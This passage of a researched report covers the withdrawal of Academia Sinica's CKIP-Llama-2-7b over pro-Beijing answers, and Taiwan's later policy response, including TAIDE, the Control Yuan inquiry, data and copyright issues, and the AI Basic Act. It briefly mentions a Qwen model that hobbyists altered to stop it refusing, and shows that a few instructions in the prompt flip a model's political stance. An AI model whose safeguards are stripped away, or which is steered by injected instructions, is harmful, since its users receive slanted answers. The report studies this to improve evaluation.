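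The evaluations of Chinese chatbots are only indirectly relevant to the academy's model, because Chinese law requires DeepSeek to restrict what its public chatbot tells people, and CKIP Lab was under no such requirement. The closer parallel is Bolt, a model from outside China whose answers lean towards Beijing under certain conditions, most likely because of its training data.

### What would a neutral answer be?

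Most of the answers that embarrassed the academy concern matters of fact, so they do not raise this question. For example, Taiwanese voters would give the same date for National Day whether they wanted unification or independence.

The right answer to a question may depend on a country the user hasn't named. People in Hong Kong, like those in Taiwan, write in traditional characters, but their National Day is 1 October. It is reasonable for a model made in Taipei to answer as if the user were Taiwanese, but its reply would be better if it named the country.

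The model was wrong to call itself Chinese, since a program has no nationality and this one came from Taipei. The people of Taiwan disagree about whether they themselves are Chinese. Most do not identify as Chinese in polls, but that does not make the minority mistaken. A fair reply about national identity would describe this division and let the user decide.

Taiwan's status involves both kinds of question. It is a fact that the People's Republic does not govern Taiwan. Taiwanese disagree about whether Taiwan is a country called the Republic of China, or the Republic of China is a country that now governs only Taiwan and some smaller islands. The Democratic Progressive Party's 1999 resolution takes the first view, and Ko reads the constitution as supporting the second.

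Ko proposes grading factual answers against the constitution, the laws made under it and the actual state of government, and reporting opinions separately. Presidents from both main parties have taken office under the constitution, which makes it a better common standard than either party's platform. Ko, a Kuomintang politician, has a political interest in this choice because the constitution's later articles refer to a future "national unification", and Ko concedes that no standard is neutral. But the factual questions Ko lists, such as who governs Taiwan and when it celebrates National Day, have the same answers whichever party writes the test.

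Keyword scoring works badly for answers to contested questions. One existing Taiwanese benchmark treats "I don't have a position" as a sign of soft censorship, although that may be a good reply when the question is whether independence is desirable. Ko applied the benchmark's rules, and those of Ko's own earlier version, to Bolt's answers. Of the 89 answers that failed, 64 did not assert Beijing's position. Some failed for reporting China's claims and others for denying them, because a sentence such as "Taiwan is not part of the People's Republic of China" contains a forbidden phrase.

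The wording of the question also affects the answer. When Ko replaced "Taiwan" with "the Republic of China (Taiwan)" in the sentence about belonging to the PRC, Bolt's probability of "yes" in simplified characters fell from 0.91 to 0.23.

### The proposed remedies

The most popular proposal was to collect more Taiwanese text. Tsai Ming-shun, an AI expert quoted by Radio Free Asia, wanted the government to fund language models and datasets. Keanu Hsieh, a social entrepreneur in technology education, told people to think of it as defence spending, according to Global Voices.

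Lee agreed, but he also raised the main objection. Taiwanese people write a great deal online, he told the Taipei Times, but much of it is gibberish, short-lived slang and quarrels on the forums PTT and Dcard. Making it usable costs money. For TAIDE, he and his colleagues preferred school curricula, exam questions, government tourist guides and a licensed archive from the Central News Agency. They left out general web text, which contains pornography, loan advertisements and scams. The sources they chose are reliable but narrow, and copyright limits how much a laboratory can add to them.

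Lin Yen-ting, who helped build the Taiwanese model TAME at National Taiwan University, explained in AmCham Taiwan's *Driving AI Sovereignty in the Face of DeepSeek Rivalry* that ordinary web collections already contain information about Taiwan, along with a much larger amount from China. To make the limited supply go further, his team wanted to pick out the information about Taiwan and train the model on it again. If a few thousand Chinese articles can shift Llama 2, as in the experiment by Waight and colleagues, a moderate amount of Taiwanese text might shift it back, though they did not try this.

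Excluding Chinese material would be more drastic. Eric Huang of the Taiwan Artificial Intelligence Association warned that a model with too little data would hallucinate more and do fewer things well. A laboratory might lose most of its data, since 85% of the documents in Ko's web sample were in simplified characters. Only about 0.8% of those both mentioned Taiwan and used Beijing's political vocabulary, so discarding them all would mostly remove harmless text.

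A narrower filter also has problems. Blocking official Chinese websites would achieve little, because only 12% of the documents that Waight and colleagues matched to state-coordinated media came from known government or news sites. Filtering for propaganda would miss the sentence "Our country's National Day is 1 October", which is true in China and mentions neither Taiwan nor the party. To catch such sentences, a laboratory would have to search for phrases such as "our country" and check which country each one refers to.

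Audrey Tang favoured looking at other base models, saying that many Taiwanese teams were considering those from Mistral, a French company, and that developers no longer needed a supercomputer to adjust a large model's behaviour. TAIDE's 2024 plans included a version built on Mistral's Mixtral 8x22B. But Tang's stated complaint about Llama 2 was that its licence was not fully open, and it seems doubtful that switching to Mistral would reduce political slant. In Ko's February test, Meta's Llama 3.3 scored 9 out of 10 in both Chinese and English, while Mistral Large 3 scored 4 in Chinese and 3 in English. The test had only ten questions and used later models than the ones Tang was comparing, but its results do not suggest that Meta was the worse choice.

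Waiting for newer base models may not help either. Messing, one of Waight's co-authors, repeated part of their work on current models and found that these models completed phrases from Chinese state media considerably more often than the older ones did.

The easiest remedy is to give the model the facts before each conversation. Ko tried this on a version of Qwen that hobbyists had altered to stop it refusing questions. The altered model still leaned towards Beijing in simplified Chinese, scoring -0.15. Four sentences of instructions, including a statement that Taiwan is a sovereign state outside Beijing's jurisdiction, raised the score to +0.95. This shows that the model follows instructions, so opposite instructions would presumably shift its answers the other way. CKIP Lab could have added a few such lines to its test page in minutes, but anyone who downloaded the model would have had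 to add them themselves.

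## What the government did next, 2024 to 2026

The Control Yuan's inquiry is the only government action on record whose stated reason was the withdrawal of CKIP-Llama-2-7b. The inquiry probably helped bring about a public collection of Taiwanese text for training AI. Most of the government's other work on language models in these years had begun before October 2023.

### TAIDE

The National Science and Technology Council (NSTC) had started TAIDE six months before the CKIP-Llama-2 controversy. It planned to gather traditional Chinese and local text, train a model on it, and let government bodies and companies build on that model. In May 2023, soon after the project began, the National Audit Office relayed complaints that TAIDE had too little money and computing power, and far less data than foreign models.

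The NSTC released TAIDE to the public in April 2024. Like CKIP-Llama-2-7b, the first version had seven billion parameters and used Llama 2 as its base model, but it was trained on different text, most of which the TAIDE team had licensed in Taiwan. According to Yang, in *NSTC releases new AI language model*, the council praised the developers of a new version that year for testing it in only four days. Nobody has documented that much testing for the academy's model.

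TAIDE has since changed base models but still builds on foreign ones. An update in February 2025 used Meta's Llama 3.1. Yao Chin-min, of the national computing centre, said in PDIS's *Taiwan’s version of ChatGPT “TAIDE” downloaded over 170,000 times* that the team could not retrain its model every time Meta updated Llama. In August 2025 TAIDE moved to Google's Gemma 3. The latest version in TAIDE's *Key Research and Development Activities Timeline* is Gemma-3-TAIDE-12b-Chat-2602, from 13 February 2026. For this version, the developers added a round of "mid-training" on Taiwanese text to teach the model more about the country and make its Chinese read less like a translation.

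Whether TAIDE is sovereign AI depends on how strictly the term is defined. The copyright scholar Chang Chung-hsin defines it in *「主權AI」合法利用著作之精進可能* (2025) as AI that relies on no foreign country for its key technology, training, algorithms, operation or data. TAIDE does not meet that definition. Hou Yi-hsiu of the Taiwan AI Academy Foundation told the Control Yuan that adapting a foreign model is like teaching foreign students, who keep their accent however long they study. A looser definition requires only that Taiwan control the later training, which gives it considerable influence over the model's answers about Taiwan.

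The download count in the PDIS article's title is a poor measure of how many people use TAIDE. Better evidence is that 22 of the 60 companies that borrowed computing power from the digital ministry in 2024 chose TAIDE as the model to fine-tune. Universities have used it for a robot that teaches Taiwanese and a search tool on farming. The NSTC says TAIDE is meant for translating between Chinese and English, writing articles and letters, and summarising, not for competing with commercial models.

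### How the blame moved

The Control Yuan's investigation report of April 2025 begins with the October 2023 withdrawal of a model from "a domestic research unit". It presents the episode as a sign that Taiwan lacks traditional Chinese text, and examines whether the government had done enough about text, computing power and testing. The three Control Yuan members who ran the inquiry consulted experts in April 2024, carried out an inspection with officials that November and questioned the agencies in December. They do not list Academia Sinica among the bodies that supplied files, although Lee Yuh-jye advised them as an expert.

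The investigators shifted blame away from the academy by attributing its use of Chinese data to a shortage of Taiwanese data. They found the Ministry of Digital Affairs (MODA) and the Executive Yuan, Taiwan's cabinet, at fault for that shortage. By law, MODA plans and coordinates data governance and open data, and the Executive Yuan has to make the ministries work together. The investigators mention the academy's model again only as a case of an institution needing better data and as a warning that the cabinet had failed to act on.

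The first step is doubtful, though the second is sound enough. The laboratory took mostly instruction data from COIG. Government reports could not simply have replaced it, because somebody would still have had to write the questions and answers. A shortage of text also doesn't explain why nobody checked the model's answers about National Day before releasing it. The investigators set out to examine testing, yet none of their four findings deals with how a laboratory should test a model before release. The findings cover data, copyright, the promotion of TAIDE, and computing power and electricity.

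The investigators did not explain why they left out the academy's release procedures. They had reason to look beyond the academy, since other institutions also needed Taiwanese data. Kaohsiung's city government, for example, had announced in December 2024 that it wanted its own model.

### The evidence on data

TAIDE had 58 training datasets from the public sector, 13 of them publications. The investigators could find only two of the 58 in full on the government's open data platform: a Ministry of Finance glossary and a list of tourist attractions in Tainan. The TAIDE team had obtained its material by approaching offices one by one. The number of datasets indicates how much negotiating this took, but it is a poor measure of how much text the team had, since a glossary and a large archive each count as one.

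The platform held more than 50,000 datasets. According to the NSTC, these were mostly statistics and lists, from which a language model can learn little about how people in Taiwan write. MODA offered the TAIDE team about 1,692 datasets after a meeting in August 2023, and the team used none of them. MODA did not know that they had gone unused, and the NSTC had given it little feedback.

MODA replied that the platform exists to list what agencies publish, and that collecting or preparing data for a particular user is not its job. This is a fair description of a platform that the government set up for transparency and public convenience. But the investigators pointed out that the government's open data rules also call for responding to public demand and cooperating across ministries. Two ministries had exchanged well over a thousand datasets without finding out whether any were useful.

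Copying text from government websites was not much easier. Of 186 sites, only four used the CC0 declaration, which gives up copyright and lets anyone reuse the contents without conditions. Three belonged to MODA and its agencies and the fourth to Yunlin County. This 2% somewhat understates how open the sites were, because agencies can also choose from three licences that allow reuse on terms such as naming the source. The TAIDE team still had to ask each agency, because contractors had produced many of the pages and an agency had sometimes bought only the right to display the words and pictures.

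The Central News Agency charged TAIDE for its material, even though the investigators count the agency as part of the public sector. ETtoday, a private news site, offered its material for free.

To show why this mattered, the investigators quoted an NSTC estimate that simplified Chinese makes up no more than 2% of OpenAI's training data and traditional Chinese less than 0.1%. These figures are rough guesses because OpenAI does not publish such a breakdown. Lee told the inquiry his own guess, which was that Chinese makes up about 2% of the text OpenAI and Meta use and that Taiwan supplies 1% of that. The 2% figure is far too high for Llama 2. All of these percentages are much less certain than the general point that Taiwan's share is very small.

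TAIDE also lost staff between its first and second phases, going from six full-time engineers to two and from 32 part-time staff to 22. The investigators found this hard to justify when the government was urging every industry to adopt AI, and feared that hardly anyone would use TAIDE, as had happened with some government phone apps. The cuts did not stop development, and three new versions have come out since the investigators questioned the agencies.

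### Copyright

Taiwan's Intellectual Property Office said in a June 2023 letter that training a model involves copying. A laboratory that wants to train on Taiwanese books or newspapers therefore needs the owners' permission unless the copying is fair use, which the courts decide case by case. The TAIDE team asked each owner for permission for this reason.

The Control Yuan found this guidance inadequate because a developer can neither ask every copyright owner for permission nor predict how a court will rule. The office replied that copyright law depends heavily on international agreement and that it needed to see how courts in Taiwan and abroad ruled. The investigators saw some basis for this. Japan allows a good deal of copying for data analysis, but American courts were still hearing cases, and Britain had put off loosening its rules. Liu Ching-yi, a legal scholar, objected that other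 countries were building AI while they argued about copyright, so Taiwan would be too late if it waited for them to settle the matter.

Lawyers who wanted change disagreed about its form. Some thought the office could relax its interpretation for training alone, since legislation takes years. Others wanted a statute, which would be clearer and harder to challenge. Chang favoured considering a statutory licence, under which developers could use works without asking but would have to pay the authors. If the fee was low, this would suit a small laboratory better than hundreds of separate negotiations.

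No new copyright statute has followed. In June 2026 a deputy head of the National Development Council, the government's planning agency, said guidelines on generative AI and copyright were still in progress, as 王苡蘋 reported in *從半導體強國邁向智慧科技國家* (2026).

### The government's answer

The Control Yuan can formally rebuke an agency by proposing "corrective measures". In this case, the investigators decided only to write to the Executive Yuan, asking it to have the ministries review the problems and report back. The Control Yuan's annual report for 2025 lists 237 such letters and 89 corrective measures.

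The Executive Yuan's reply does not appear to be public. According to the Control Yuan's closing record, three of its committees closed the case on 14 April 2026. In that record, the Control Yuan credits the inquiry with a training corpus (a collection of text for AI developers), a guideline on data management, an NSTC cloud service for building models and a bill on data.

The corpus is the most substantial of these. The Ministry of Digital Affairs told legislators in April 2026 that it had gone online on 24 December 2025 and that more than 200 agencies had worked on it. It includes policy plans, research reports and government publications, and by the time of the ministry's report it had over 3,000 datasets and 1.1 billion tokens. The Control Yuan gives a figure of 1.2 billion tokens by "April 2025", but the corpus did not open until eight months after that, so the date is probably a slip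 for April 2026.

For comparison, Atom-7B's developers reported about ninety times as much Chinese text. The corpus is too small to pretrain a good model from scratch, and its official prose covers a narrow range. It is better suited to adapting an existing model, and should be particularly useful for teaching it about names, institutions and public holidays. MODA also wrote a standard licence for the corpus and lets foreign developers apply. If some of them use it, Taiwanese facts could enter the base models that Taiwan's laboratories depend on.

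The inquiry is less clearly responsible for the data bill, which would promote the opening, sharing and reuse of data. MODA was already drafting the bill in 2024, as the investigators noted when they complained that the ministry was slow. The investigators may have sped up its work. MODA published the draft for comment in June 2025 and presented it with the corpus plan that July, as reported in TVBS News' *Taiwan’s digital ministry unveils AI language database plan* (2025).

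A deputy digital minister had told the investigators that the bill would shield officials from liability for releasing data but contained no penalties. Agencies could therefore continue to withhold their text. MODA's report to legislators gives 31 October 2025 as the date it sent the bill to the Executive Yuan, while its *Data Innovation & Utilization Act (Draft)* gives March 2026. The Executive Yuan was still reviewing the bill when the Control Yuan closed the case.

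### DeepSeek and other Chinese products

In early 2025 the government told public bodies not to use the newly popular DeepSeek because of the risk to information security. The main fear was that officials' questions and documents would end up in China. Nothing on record connects the ban to the academy's model, which ran in Taiwan and had instead caused concern because of what it had learned.

Restrictions widened when an amended cybersecurity law took effect on 1 December 2025. MODA told legislators that the law bars government bodies from downloading, installing or using products that endanger national cybersecurity, including Chinese-brand communications and computing products. Ministries can extend limits to certain organisations outside government. How the law applies to training data is less clear. An openly published dataset such as COIG is hardly a branded product, so a public laboratory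 could perhaps train a model on converted Chinese text without breaking the law.

The Control Yuan had taken a more relaxed view of Chinese AI in the same inquiry. After a complaint that Taiwan's weather service and air force were using Pangu, a weather model from the Chinese company Huawei, its investigators found too little evidence of wrongdoing. The weather service ran the open-source program on its own internal network to study its accuracy, and neither body used it in routine forecasting. The investigators also quoted Hou's advice that Taiwanese developers should study how DeepSeek had saved computing power. Both positions are compatible with the ban, which kept officials from sending information to a Chinese service, because learning from a Chinese model or running it offline carries much less risk of doing so.

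### The AI Basic Act

The legislature passed the Artificial Intelligence Basic Act on 23 December 2025, and it came into force on 14 January 2026. Bills for such a law predate the academy's model, so the Act was not a response to it. In *人工智慧基本法與智慧財產權之保護* (2026), Chang traces the first bill to May 2019 and another, from the Taiwan People's Party, to September 2022. A law journal printed a draft with explanatory notes in September 2023, just before the model came out.

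Article 13, the part closest to the dispute, requires the government to set up ways to open, share and reuse data, and to improve the quality and quantity of the data that AI uses in Taiwan. The government must also ensure that training and its results "suffice to display" the country's diverse cultural values and protect intellectual property. The NSTC's draft of July 2024 already had a very similar clause, so the Control Yuan's report of April 2025 did not inspire it. The draft appeared after the academy's embarrassment, and the NSTC may have had that in mind, but there is no mention of it in the drafting notes that the Control Yuan quotes. The final text extended the clause to the model's output, which matters here because people had complained about the model's answers.

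Article 13 imposes duties on the government and sets no test for whether a model displays Taiwan's values well enough. Chang calls the Act "soft law". It states principles and leaves ministries to write the rules that bind anyone outside the government.

Article 17 is the relevant clause for a laboratory that releases a test model. It requires the government to settle who is liable when high-risk AI causes harm, but exempts research until developers test a system in a real environment or use it to provide a product or service. CKIP-Llama-2-7b would probably have lost the exemption because it had a public test page. Even then, the article would have had little effect unless the authorities had already written the liability rules and counted a general chatbot as high-risk.

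Article 19 might also apply to the academy. It requires the government to assess the risks when it uses AI to do its work or provide a service, and to adopt rules for that use. A chatbot on a national academy's website is arguably such a service. However, the article seems to be meant for ordinary agencies, and it does not require anyone to test a model's answers before releasing the model.

MODA's AI evaluation centre can run such tests. By the end of 2025, it had tested 90 models and products submitted by companies. It had also tested 77 open models from international companies, using university entrance exam questions and questions about Taiwanese values. The Act does not require laboratories to take such a test, though they could learn a lot from one. The ministry is aware of the danger of rushing a release. In its *AI 應用發展兒少影響評估報告* (2026), an assessment of AI's effects on children, experts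 ranked companies' release of AI without adequate testing ninth among 18 risks.

### The national committee

The Act also required a national committee under the premier, which the Executive Yuan announced on 21 May 2026. Premier Cho Jung-tai gave agencies until July to assess the risks of the AI they use and a year to adopt internal rules (Chung, 2026, *Executive Yuan announces new AI committee*). Ministries have until January 2028 to introduce rules for the industries they oversee.

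At the committee's first meeting, on 23 June, Cho said that Taiwan's sovereign AI should rest on local data and on free and democratic values. The Central News Agency's *卓榮泰定調主權AI* (2026) lists education, medicine, finance and justice as the fields for the first demonstrations. Work on a financial model had already begun, with 16 financial institutions taking part. A model that advises on loans or court cases must apply the right country's law, so mistakes like those of October 2023 would do more harm in such work than on Academia Sinica's test page.

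The detailed rules will take more time. In September 2026 the NSTC's deputy head, Su Chen-kang, said the government would take two years from the Act's passage to set up its systems for managing risk and data (謝, 2026, *AI「降速」聲浪！政院：AI發展與應用仍是全球重要趨勢*).
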